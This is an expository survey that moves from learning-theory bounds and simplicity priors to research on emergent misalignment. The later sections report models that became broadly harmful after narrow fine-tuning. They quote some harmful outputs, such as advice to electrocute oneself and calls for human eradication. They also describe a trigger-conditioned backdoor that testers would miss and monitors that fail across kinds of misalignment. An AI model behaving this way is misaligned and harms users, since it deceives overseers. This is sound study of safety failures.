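Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to the argument that simple functions should work well again because they have worked well before. Suppose a learner has already seen the complete solutions to many problems of this kind. Each solution is one of 19¹⁹ possible functions, about 2 × 10²⁴, which can be numbered. The sequence of problems is then itself an unknown function, from a problem's place in the sequence to the number of its solution. Whatever the earlier solutions were, each of the 19¹⁹ functions comes next in equally many of the possible sequences.

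Evolution also needs an initial bias towards some functions to generalise to new inputs, because selection can act on such a bias but cannot create the first one. Suppose each creature in a population computes one fixed function and survives the day only if it gives the right answer, f(x) = x, for that day's input. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those right. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new input, the same as guessing among the 19 possible answers. The survivors do better if simple functions were more common at the start, as they might be if molecules form simple computing devices more easily than complicated ones.

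None of this shows that learning fails in practice. The count assumes that all functions are equally likely, which is a very implausible claim about the world. But a better assumption would still need grounds other than the observations.

### A bound for two sources of data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what someone must know about the relation between two sources of data to transfer a rule from one to the other. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of current users and then given to a new user. Write ε_S(h) for the error rate of a rule h on the training source and ε_T(h) for its error rate on the new one. For every rule h in the class,

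ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + λ

Any two rules in the class disagree with each other at some rate on each source. Half the divergence, ½D, is the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the two sources that any single rule in the class achieves.

Suppose the filter misjudges 3 per cent of current users' messages, some rule in the class misjudges 1 per cent of messages from each source, and the rate at which two rules in the class disagree never changes by more than 10 percentage points between the sources. Then the filter misjudges at most 3 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 15 per cent of the new user's messages.

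The proof compares h with h\*, the rule that achieves λ. On the new source, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new source is at most ½D higher than on the training source, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these up gives the bound.

Researchers can approximate D without labels by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. But λ depends on the new user's labels, so Ben-David and colleagues have to assume that it is small, on the grounds that people mostly agree about what counts as spam. If the new user wants newsletters that everyone else considers spam, unlabelled messages will not reveal this. Zhao warns that a popular technique, which trains a network to hide which source an input came from, can reduce D while raising λ, because the information it removes may be relevant to the label.

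### The pixel that was always red

Aaronson and colleagues give an example where the bound is useless, although nobody would expect the network to have any difficulty. The network learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and the top-left pixel of every training photograph happens to be red. In the new photographs, that pixel is yellow.

Suppose the class contains two rules, one of which answers "cat" when the photograph shows a cat. The other computes "cat XOR yellow", which is true when exactly one of the two conditions holds, so it is right when the pixel is red and wrong when it is yellow. The two rules agree on every training photograph and disagree on every new one. Their rate of disagreement rises from 0 to 1, so ½D is 1. Even if λ is zero and a rule makes no training errors, the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent on the new photographs.

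A cleverer proof would not help, because the learner might have acquired the second rule, which fits the training data perfectly and which a network can represent almost as easily as the first. Any guarantee that covers every rule in the class that fits the data must therefore allow for a classifier that calls every new cat a dog. Zhao proves more generally that if some inputs occur in use but never in training, two problems can have identical training data and opposite labels on those inputs, so no learner that sees only the training data can do well on both.

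Cases that are merely rare in training are less of an obstacle. Aaronson and colleagues extend Blumer and colleagues' 1989 theorem to situations where cases that are rare in training are more common in use. Suppose that every event with a probability of at least ε in use is at least r times as probable in training as in use. Then about 1/r times as many examples are enough. If legal questions make up 1 per cent of the training data and 10 per cent of the questions users ask, r is at most 0.1, so the learner needs at least ten times as many examples. For the yellow pixel, r is zero and no number of examples is enough.

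Developers could add training photographs with yellow pixels, on which the XOR rule would make mistakes. This would fix the problem for that pixel, but not for other features that happen to be constant in the training data. Zhao makes the same point about methods that look for relations holding across several training environments. These methods can expose a misleading feature only if it varies between the environments.

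### Rules that use few features

The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues adds a premise about which rules the learner considers. Let each input have n features, and call a rule k-sparse if its answer depends on at most k of them. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules allowed on any fixed set of k features. If the true rule is k-sparse, the number of examples needed is about

(d + k log n)/ε

times a constant and the factor log(1/(δε)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule that fits all the examples is then wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the training source. The same limit holds for any other source that matches the training source on the features used by the true rule, the learned rule or both. In all other features the two sources may differ completely.

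The proof is short. Whether the learned rule and the true rule disagree about an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in the training source and the new source, the rules disagree equally often in both. The learned rule therefore has the same error rate on the new source as on the training source, where the 1989 theorem bounds it.

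The term k log n arises because the learner does not know which k of the n features matter. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose them, and the union of M classes of VC dimension d has VC dimension at most 4d + 10 log M. Since M is at most nᵏ here, log M is at most k log n. With k = 10, increasing n from ten thousand to a million raises k log n only from 92 to 138.

When both sources are the same and there is no limit on sparsity, the theorem reduces to the 1989 bound, up to a constant, because there is only one set of features to choose and the search adds nothing to the bound. The statistical part of the argument still comes entirely from the old theorem. The new theorem adds the condition under which the old one's conclusion carries over to another source.

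As the photographs show, that condition has to include the features of the learned rule. Suppose that recognising a cat takes exactly k features, so the XOR rule needs k + 1. A learner limited to k features cannot learn the XOR rule, but one allowed k + 1 can. The theorem still applies in that case, but its guarantee for the XOR rule covers only sources with a red pixel. The theorem therefore identifies the changes under which a given rule will keep working, but does not ensure that the learner finds a rule that works under the change it will meet. Since too high a limit allows the XOR rule, the learner should prefer the sparsest rule that fits.

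### Green and grue

In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle with the same structure. Call something "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every observation of a green emerald so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are grue as well as the hypothesis that they are green. The puzzle is what justifies expecting emeralds to be green rather than blue in 2031.

Aaronson and colleagues model the grue problem with two features, the time t and a variable e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The learner must predict whether the stone is green. The "green" rule answers e, while the "grue" rule answers e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards. Both fit everything observed so far, but the green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two. If rules may use just one feature (k = 1), only the green rule remains, since time alone does not distinguish emeralds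 from sapphires. The distribution of t changes completely after 2030, but this doesn't matter because neither the learned rule nor the true rule uses t.

Goodman answered the charge that grue is needlessly complicated by pointing out that people who grew up with "grue" as a basic concept would find "green" complicated, because they could define it only by mentioning a date. The same argument works against sparsity. If we replace e with a feature e′ that equals e before the date and 1 − e after it, the grue rule outputs e′ and uses one feature, while the green rule needs both e′ and t.

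The solution therefore depends on assuming that we observe the world through certain privileged features, such as those of sight and hearing. Aaronson and colleagues weaken this assumption somewhat by extending the theorem to rules that depend on a few linear combinations of the features, called subspace juntas. Rotating the coordinates then makes no difference, but the VC dimension can grow in proportion to n instead of log n. The extension also does not solve Goodman's problem, because e′ is not a linear combination of e and t.

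### Whether trained networks are sparse

The paper's only experiment uses logistic regression, not a neural network. Aaronson and colleagues trained the model on census records from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on records from Texas. They varied a penalty that pushes coefficients to exactly zero. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over people above and below the threshold.

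| Columns used, out of 711 | New Californian records | Texan records |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 311 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 604 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

As the number of columns rose from 102 to 702, accuracy hardly changed in California but fell by more than nine points in Texas. No test on Californian records would have revealed this drop. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an association. They cannot check the theorem's condition because they do not know which columns the true rule uses. A weaker penalty also allows larger coefficients, which may cause some of the drop.

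Taken literally, the theorem hardly ever applies to an ordinary network. Training starts from random weights on every input, including a pixel that never changes, and normally doesn't set any of them to exactly zero. The network's answer can therefore depend slightly on every input, and the two sources would then have to match on all of them. Aaronson and colleagues prove versions for sources that match only approximately, but not for rules that are only approximately sparse.

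It is more plausible that a network depends on a few directions. When the network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three, its weights clustered around three directions, and the network that adds modulo 113 relied on five frequencies. Both were small networks trained on problems known to have such a solution. Nobody has shown anything comparable for the whole behaviour of a large model.

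Sparsity can also favour the wrong rule. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by whether the background contains water. If nearly every water bird in the training photographs is on water, the background may take fewer features to recognise than the bird, so a learner that favours sparse rules could end up using the background.

### Prediction from everything already known

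Ebtekar and colleagues propose a different premise, which does not need a fixed list of features. They start from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It predicts a sequence of bits by averaging the predictions of all possible computer programs, giving a program of b bits a weight of about 2^(−b).

The average is never much worse than any of the programs in it. Loss is measured here in bits, as for language models. If a program has weight w, the average gives the whole sequence at least w times the probability that the program gives it. The average's total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) higher than the program's, which is about b bits for a program b bits long. Over a million bits of data, a 100-bit program can beat the average by at most about 0.0001 bits of loss per bit of data. This holds for every possible sequence, so the later data need not resemble the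 earlier data.

The penalty is large when the competitor is a long, specialised program that draws on a lot of background knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let all the programs consult whatever information the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can download it. Large existing software likewise counts as short for anyone who can fetch it with a short command.

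Write q for the available information, p for the code of a rival predictor and x for the data. Their main theorem is

loss of Solomonoff induction with q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x given q) + a constant

where I(p : x given q) is the number of bits that p reveals about x beyond what q already reveals. A rival can win by a wide margin only if its code contains extra information about these particular data. A second theorem shows that no short program can be expected to generate much information of this kind, even with the help of random numbers. A predictor with next year's sports results written into its code would win easily, but nobody is in a position to write it. One with a million random bits in its code gains almost nothing from them, because they are unrelated to the data.

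In the example with 19 values, a short program can settle on f(x) = x after the first observation. A program can single out the cubic before seeing all three observations only if a programmer writes equivalent information into its code. The preference for the line is therefore a claim about which predictors people can obtain, not about the world. Ebtekar and colleagues develop this idea from the work of the philosopher Gerhard Schurz.

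Their guarantee only covers how Solomonoff induction performs relative to other predictors that people could have built. If the data stop following any pattern that the available information could reveal, all of them fail. The comparison can still help locate the cause of a failure. If an ideal predictor with the same training photographs would also have relied on the water behind the birds, a better learning algorithm would not solve the problem. The developers would have to identify what people know about birds that the training data left out, and supply it.

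### Objections to universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues name several critics of the view that Solomonoff induction is the gold standard for inference, including the philosophers Sven Neth and Tom Sterkenburg, who co-wrote the mango example. Ebtekar and colleagues also adopt Sterkenburg's question of what low complexity is relative to, and why.

As with compression bounds, "short" is relative to a language, and a suitable choice of language can give Solomonoff's prior any distribution over sequences of a fixed length. Ebtekar and colleagues reply by including in q every language the learner has, so that switching to a better one requires only a short pointer. This is convincing for long sequences. But the theorem contains a constant that depends on the underlying computer, and the three observations in the example carry only about 13 bits, so a constant of that size could cancel the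 whole preference for the line. The reply also doesn't refute Goodman, since people whose existing software and records used "grue" as a basic concept would have a different vantage point. Ebtekar and colleagues make this dependence on background explicit and accept it.

In practice, nobody can carry out the calculation, because no general method can determine which programs will go on producing output. For any predictor that a computer can run, another predictor, about equally fast, confidently predicts the opposite each time and can outperform it by an unlimited margin on some sequence. Some approximations can compete with all fast, short programs, but their running time grows exponentially with the length of those programs. A program length of 100 bits multiplies the running time by about 10³⁰.

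The replies to these two objections are hard to combine. Changing the language makes only a constant difference if the average includes every program. A practical approximation has to leave out some programs, and the choice of language may then have effects that more data do not remove.

The main theorem also applies only to probabilistic predictions scored by logarithmic loss. If the predictor must answer 0 or 1 and loses a point for each mistake, there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time. On the same sequence, at least one of two fixed strategies, always answering 0 or always answering 1, would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally and suspect that a modified bound may be provable, but they leave this to future work.

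### Evidence that networks prefer simple functions

Whether either premise helps to explain real networks depends on which functions those networks tend to compute. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, examined a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, almost all of which the network can compute. The researchers set the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded which function the network computed each time.

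If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and the researchers would never have seen the same one twice. But according to the curve fitted to their results, the most common function appears in about one random network in 89. They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method shortened the list of its 128 answers. All the common functions were simple by this measure. A convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs showed a similar pattern.

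A correlation of this kind leaves open whether the preference for simplicity makes networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by varying the preference. In networks with a certain type of unit, drawing the initial weights from a wider range makes complex functions more common. They trained a network with a strong preference and one with a weak preference on 64 of the 128 inputs, until neither made any training errors, and tested both on the other 64. The network with the weak preference did much worse when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance, as the No Free Lunch count implies.

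The weak preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but it was still too weak because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with every bit, all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If it falls only by a factor of 1.8 per bit, the functions at one level of complexity are together about 190 times as likely as those 50 bits simpler.

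Mingard and colleagues also tried a hard limit, discarding every function above a chosen complexity. As they raised the limit beyond the complexity of the target, the random learner's error grew linearly, as the finite-class bound would suggest. The error of the network with the strong preference hardly changed. This is good evidence for what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

These experiments provide less evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the training and test inputs were random halves of the same 128 and so came from the same source. The PAC-Bayes bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis later derived from the same preference also assumes a single source for both. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question whether the preference extends to all short programs and what it implies for practical training methods. They cite networks that researchers trained on the output of random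 programs to imitate Solomonoff induction. They point out that the training data cannot fully explain why these networks do well on new inputs, so some of the bias must have existed before training.

A preference for simplicity also has to be strong enough to decide between the rules being compared. It would favour "cat" over "cat XOR yellow", but the second rule is only slightly longer and is consistent with every training photograph.

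### The premise the classical theorems leave out

The classical theorems cannot distinguish the rule "cat" from the rule "cat XOR yellow". Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if every rule in a class of yes-or-no classifiers is changed to give the opposite answer whenever the pixel is yellow, the new class has the same VC dimension as the old one. The change reverses the same answers for every rule, so labellings that differed before still differ, and both classes can label any set of photographs in the same number of ways. Rademacher complexity is unaffected for a similar reason, and so is a PAC-Bayes bound if the prior and the posterior change together. Every guarantee for the class that contains "cat" therefore also holds for the class that contains "cat XOR yellow".

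If the prior stays fixed, a PAC-Bayes or compression bound differs only slightly between "cat" and the XOR rule. If "cat" takes 1,000 bits to describe and the XOR rule takes 1,010, then with 100,000 examples the penalty rises from 5.90 to 5.93 percentage points. The bounds should be almost the same, because the two rules have exactly the same risk on photographs with a red pixel and differ only on photographs that the training source never produces.

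A claim about inputs unlike the training data needs a premise about which of the rules that fit the training data the learner prefers. Theorems that assume all the data come from a single source do not supply one. Aaronson and colleagues assume sparsity in privileged features, and Ebtekar and colleagues assume a preference for what is accessible from the learner's vantage point. Ben-David and colleagues make no such assumption, so their bound has to allow for the worst rule that fits.

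Ebtekar and colleagues apply the point to AI safety with a word modelled on "grue". For any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding when people use the system, a response is "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. A model trained only on safe responses has therefore also been trained only on saferous ones. They suggest that most techniques for getting a language model to ignore its safety training work by introducing such a condition. A developer who expects the model to stay safe is assuming that training favours "safe" over "saferous", and more examples in which the condition holds do not test that assumption.

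## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Harmful training data about a single subject fit the rules "do harm" and "do harm on this subject" equally well. In early 2025, Jan Betley and his co-authors discovered by accident that a model trained on such data can learn something closer to the broader rule, though most people would expect it to learn the narrower one.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated human eradication. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.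 *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts in a survey had failed to predict it.

Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as having a harmless educational purpose, as Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) note in *Follow the Gradient*. So it matters that the model gives the flawed code to someone who has not asked for it, and not just that the code is flawed. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It was then misaligned only when the trigger was present, so testers who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

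By classical standards, this fine-tuning succeeded. The model learned to write insecure code, and its fine-tuning loss does not depend on how it answers questions about money or politics. An explanation has to show why those answers changed anyway, and why they became harmful.

### How robust the effect is

Most researchers measure the effect with a judge, a second model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Reported rates of misaligned answers vary widely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, cite 14-billion-weight models that gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report 4.48 per cent for a 32-billion-weight model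 they trained on bad medical advice.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the effect does not depend on code. They wrote sets of 6,000 questions with incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on any one set made it broadly misaligned. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health answers were incorrect or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

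The size of the effect depends on details that have little to do with harm. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed at first to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but differences in response length largely explained this result. After the researchers corrected for length, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment can behave badly in quite different ways. Domingues and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. The effect is therefore real, but an explanation also has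 to account for the different forms it takes.

### The general solution is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow solution most people would have expected, giving harmful answers on one subject only, but that this requires adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows as the model's predictions move away from its original ones. Compared with the narrow solution, general misalignment reached a lower loss, was more robust to perturbations and had more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text.

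The small network from earlier, with output a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, illustrates this. Let x₁ be 1 for every question and x₂ be 1 only for medical questions, and let an output of 1 stand for a harmful answer. All the training examples are medical, so any coefficients a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ that add up to 1 fit them perfectly. With a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.1 and both b's starting at zero, gradient descent ends, as before, with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01. A question about money, for which x₂ is 0, then gets an output of 0.99, so training on harmful medical answers has made the network give harmful answers to non-medical questions too.

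Training reaches the general solution here because it requires less change. If only one of the b's can change, and only by 0.5, changing b₁ raises the output to 0.5 and leaves a squared error of 0.25, while changing b₂ raises the output to only 0.05 and leaves an error of 0.90. Penalising the output for non-medical questions reverses the result, and training ends with coefficients of 0 and 1.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They tried several ways of varying the learning rate during training, looking for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong example, but acknowledge that their runs may not have reached meaningfully different solutions. In general, models with lower loss on the narrow data gave more harmful answers to other questions.

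In classical terms, this is an Occam preference, which a simplicity prior expresses. The pre-trained model can supply the code, as in the compression bounds for fine-tuning. If "do harm" takes 50 bits in this code and "do harm on medical questions" takes 60, the general rule has 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times the prior weight of the narrow one. More medical examples cannot change that ratio, because both rules predict them equally well. The translation therefore keeps the most important practical point, that more data of the same kind will not make the model learn the narrow rule.

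However, nobody has measured these lengths. Soligo and colleagues measured loss and stability. The general solution had lower loss, so the model learned it partly because it fit the data better, and explaining that part does not require a classical prior. The translation also does not easily explain the many cases in which fine-tuning stays narrow. If a model learns "do harm" rather than "do harm on medical questions" because the first is shorter in English, then a model trained to answer medical questions in French should learn to answer everything in French. Which general rules are short for a model depends on what it learned in pre-training (in the small network, on a₁ and a₂), and Occam's razor does not specify that.

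### Characters learned in pre-training

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activations (the values its units take for a given input) into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text, then looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked about a thousand that seemed most promising. They then tested whether adding a feature to the original model's activations made that model misaligned, and whether subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations improved the answers.

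Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest is most active, in ordinary text, in speech by morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity separated all the misaligned models in their comparison from all the aligned ones. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models that had been rewarded for wrong answers.

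Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pre-training, since its text contains many kinds of speaker. Some of these characters are more likely to give bad advice, so when the model is fine-tuned on bad advice, strengthening one of them lowers the training loss. This also strengthens the character's other habits. Runjin Chen and co-authors found related "persona vectors" by comparing a model's activations under instructions to be evil and to be kind. Both prompts and fine-tuning can shift the model's activations along these vectors.

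*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) turned this idea into a general account of AI assistants. It describes the assistant as a character that the language model simulates. On this account, pre-training gives the model a distribution over possible characters, and each later training example, an input x paired with an output y, gives more weight to characters that would answer x with y. This is Bayesian updating, as in Xie and colleagues' explanation of in-context learning, with characters in place of hidden concepts and training examples in place of the prompt.

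Suppose a malicious assistant starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 against a careful one, and each piece of insecure code is 50 times as likely to come from the malicious one. After three independent examples, the odds are 50³ to 1,000, or 125 to 1 in favour of the malicious assistant. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would provide it, so the odds barely move. This accounts for the educational control and for inoculation prompting, in which developers reduce the spread of a bad behaviour by requesting it in the training prompts. The technique was introduced with a different explanation, which is that a request makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less.

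The persona account also covers results unrelated to harm. A model trained to use archaic bird names may answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. On this account, it does so because a speaker who uses such names is more likely to have lived then. A preference for short rules explains this answer less easily.

### What Bayes' rule keeps and loses

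Marks and colleagues state their model in terms of Bayesian updating, so the translation is close. It also shows where this account depends on the previous one. A character who is harmful only when writing code predicts the insecure code just as well as one who is harmful in general, so training on that code doesn't change their relative odds. The explanation therefore depends on how common each character is in pre-training text, and nobody has measured those prior weights.

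If fine-tuning were exact updating, the model should also end up playing a single character almost all the time. If each of 6,000 independent examples were only one per cent more likely under one character than another, the odds in favour of that character would be 1.01⁶⁰⁰⁰, or more than 10²⁵ to 1. Yet many emergently misaligned models answer most questions normally. A defender of the theory could reply that a villain may also behave well most of the time, or that successive examples repeat much the same evidence, but either reply makes the theory harder to test. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to equate fine-tuning with conditioning a probability distribution on evidence.

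Another difficulty with the persona account is that a suitable character is easy to find after the fact. Marks and colleagues list malicious, subversive and sarcastic people as likely to write insecure code. An incompetent programmer, who has no reason to want to harm humanity, would be at least as natural a guess. If the model had merely become careless, the account could have explained that too.

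Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is. On one view, the language model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it has its own aims and only plays the assistant. They mention an experiment in which the text described a coin toss that would decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had to do. When asked to continue the user's side, the model wrote the outcome that led to the task it preferred 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent of the time. The original pre-trained model usually showed no such preference. The assistant's preferences thus affected text that was meant to come from the user, but Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle the question.

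### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues think that talk of characters makes the phenomenon look more mysterious than it is. They propose that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts and weakens with distance. To test this, they recorded activations in the middle layers of a model before the harmful fine-tuning. The average over the fine-tuning prompts served as the centre of the training data, and the distance of any other prompt was one minus the cosine similarity between its activations and that centre. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

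They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its answers to 822 everyday prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil). Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and ranges from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the average was only −0.07, so prompts near the training data had not already been drawing consistently worse answers.

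The figure makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts, because Li and colleagues grouped prompts of similar distance into bins of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation that distance does not explain. If distance accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation between single prompts, a correlation of about −0.22, the correlation between averages of 20 could still be about −0.72. They also reported the layer with the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Open-ended prompts, which leave a model more freedom to answer harmfully, tended to be closer to the training data for the medical, financial and sports datasets, but not for insecure code.

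Li and colleagues ran a more direct test by rewriting bad medical advice as functions in a program, which changed the format of the training data but not the content. This cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. A drop is expected if similarity between the training data and the test questions matters, because most of the questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks. The result is harder to explain with the persona account, because someone who gives dangerous medical advice is just as malicious when they write it as code.

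The classical counterpart is kernel regression, which also predicts from similarity. In the small network above, the neural tangent kernel at the start of training is a₁²x₁x₁′ + a₂²x₂x₂′. The kernel is 1.01 for two medical questions and 1 for a medical question and one about money. Kernel regression therefore gives the money question an output of 1/1.01, or 0.99, the same as training produced. In this example, "the general solution is easier to learn" and "the new question is similar to the training data" describe the same fact, because a large a₁ makes the general solution easy to learn and also makes all questions similar.

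The translation keeps the idea that the model's features before fine-tuning determine how far a change will spread. But a kernel method also uses the training answers, whereas Li and colleagues' distance depends only on the prompts. A dataset that paired the same prompts with good medical advice would have the same centre, so each test question's distance would be unchanged. The distance can therefore indicate where behaviour will change most, but not whether it will become harmful.

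Distance also hardly predicted the effects of small changes to a prompt. Adding a random token or two to the end of a question sometimes changed the harmfulness of the answers drastically, with average spreads of 52 to 74 points. Li and colleagues did better with a direction fitted to the harmfulness scores, which reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but they could fit it only after fine-tuning the model and scoring its answers. The same limitation applies to the statistical models that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fitted to activations from before fine-tuning, which explained 22 to 52 per cent of the variation in later alignment scores.

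Reddy and colleagues came closer to measuring the kernel itself by comparing the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs with those of harmful answers from a misaligned model. A small training step on one example changes the loss on another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. When one insecure and one secure program were picked at random, the insecure program's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 86.5 per cent of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50. This suggests that insecure code and advice to rob a bank can push the weights in similar directions even though the texts look nothing alike. Since the gradients came from models that were already misaligned, the result does not show that the misalignment could have been predicted before training.

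### Whether all misaligned models share a mechanism

Soligo and colleagues report that models trained on different harmful datasets converge to the same direction in activation space, and that changing the activations along this direction can control the misalignment. Li and colleagues dispute this. They found that the directions were similar when the datasets had similar formats, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 between models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice. The similarity between models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, so their directions were practically unrelated.

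They also tested the effect of removing different misalignment directions from the 32-billion-weight model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28 per cent. A monitor based on one kind of misalignment could therefore fail to detect another.

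This does not rule out a shared mechanism of some other kind. Wang and colleagues found the toxic feature active in all their misaligned models, including the one trained on code, although that model also had the most distinctive mix of features and behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, by their role in misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked locations recurred in every fine-tuned model. Models may use some of the same components without sharing a single direction.

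Li and colleagues' other argument against the persona account is weaker. They compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil, and found that on average only the fine-tuned ones became less harmful with distance. But the results varied widely between models. For Olmo, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was nearly the same after fine-tuning (−0.65) as with the evil prompt (−0.66). The persona account also doesn't imply that a crude instruction would select the same character as fine-tuning on thousands of examples.

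### Twenty-four traits

Emergent misalignment is one case of a wider question, which is how training that strengthens one trait affects the others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied this for 24 traits, from honesty and cooperation to spitefulness and power-seeking. They used three models and up to four methods of strengthening a trait: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own answers for showing the trait. They then measured the changes in every other trait, which they call spillover. On average, spillover was about a quarter as large as the intended change.

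The table shows how well various methods predicted the spillover from fine-tuning on example answers.

| Predictor | Spearman correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from training other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model | about 0.35 |
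| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

The best predictor of the experiment's result was the result of running it on another model. The models may agree partly because they were trained on the same answers, which were mostly written by another AI model and carry cues about many traits besides the intended one. Agreement between models was still 0.63 with reinforcement learning, which does not use those answers.

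Forecasts based on system prompts, which take far less computation than training, scored 0.58, but a forecast that ignored the trained trait and averaged the spillover from all the others did equally well. Each model drifts in characteristic ways whatever trait is trained. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B partly undid the character its developers had given it and moved it back towards its pre-trained version, so it showed less concern for the user and refused fewer harmful requests.

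Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor the models themselves were good at predicting how training on one trait would affect another. Hunter and colleagues asked each model whether the second trait would increase, decrease or stay the same. In one version of the question, they first asked the model to reflect on the persona account, and in another they showed it sample training data. The models got the direction right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for Claude.

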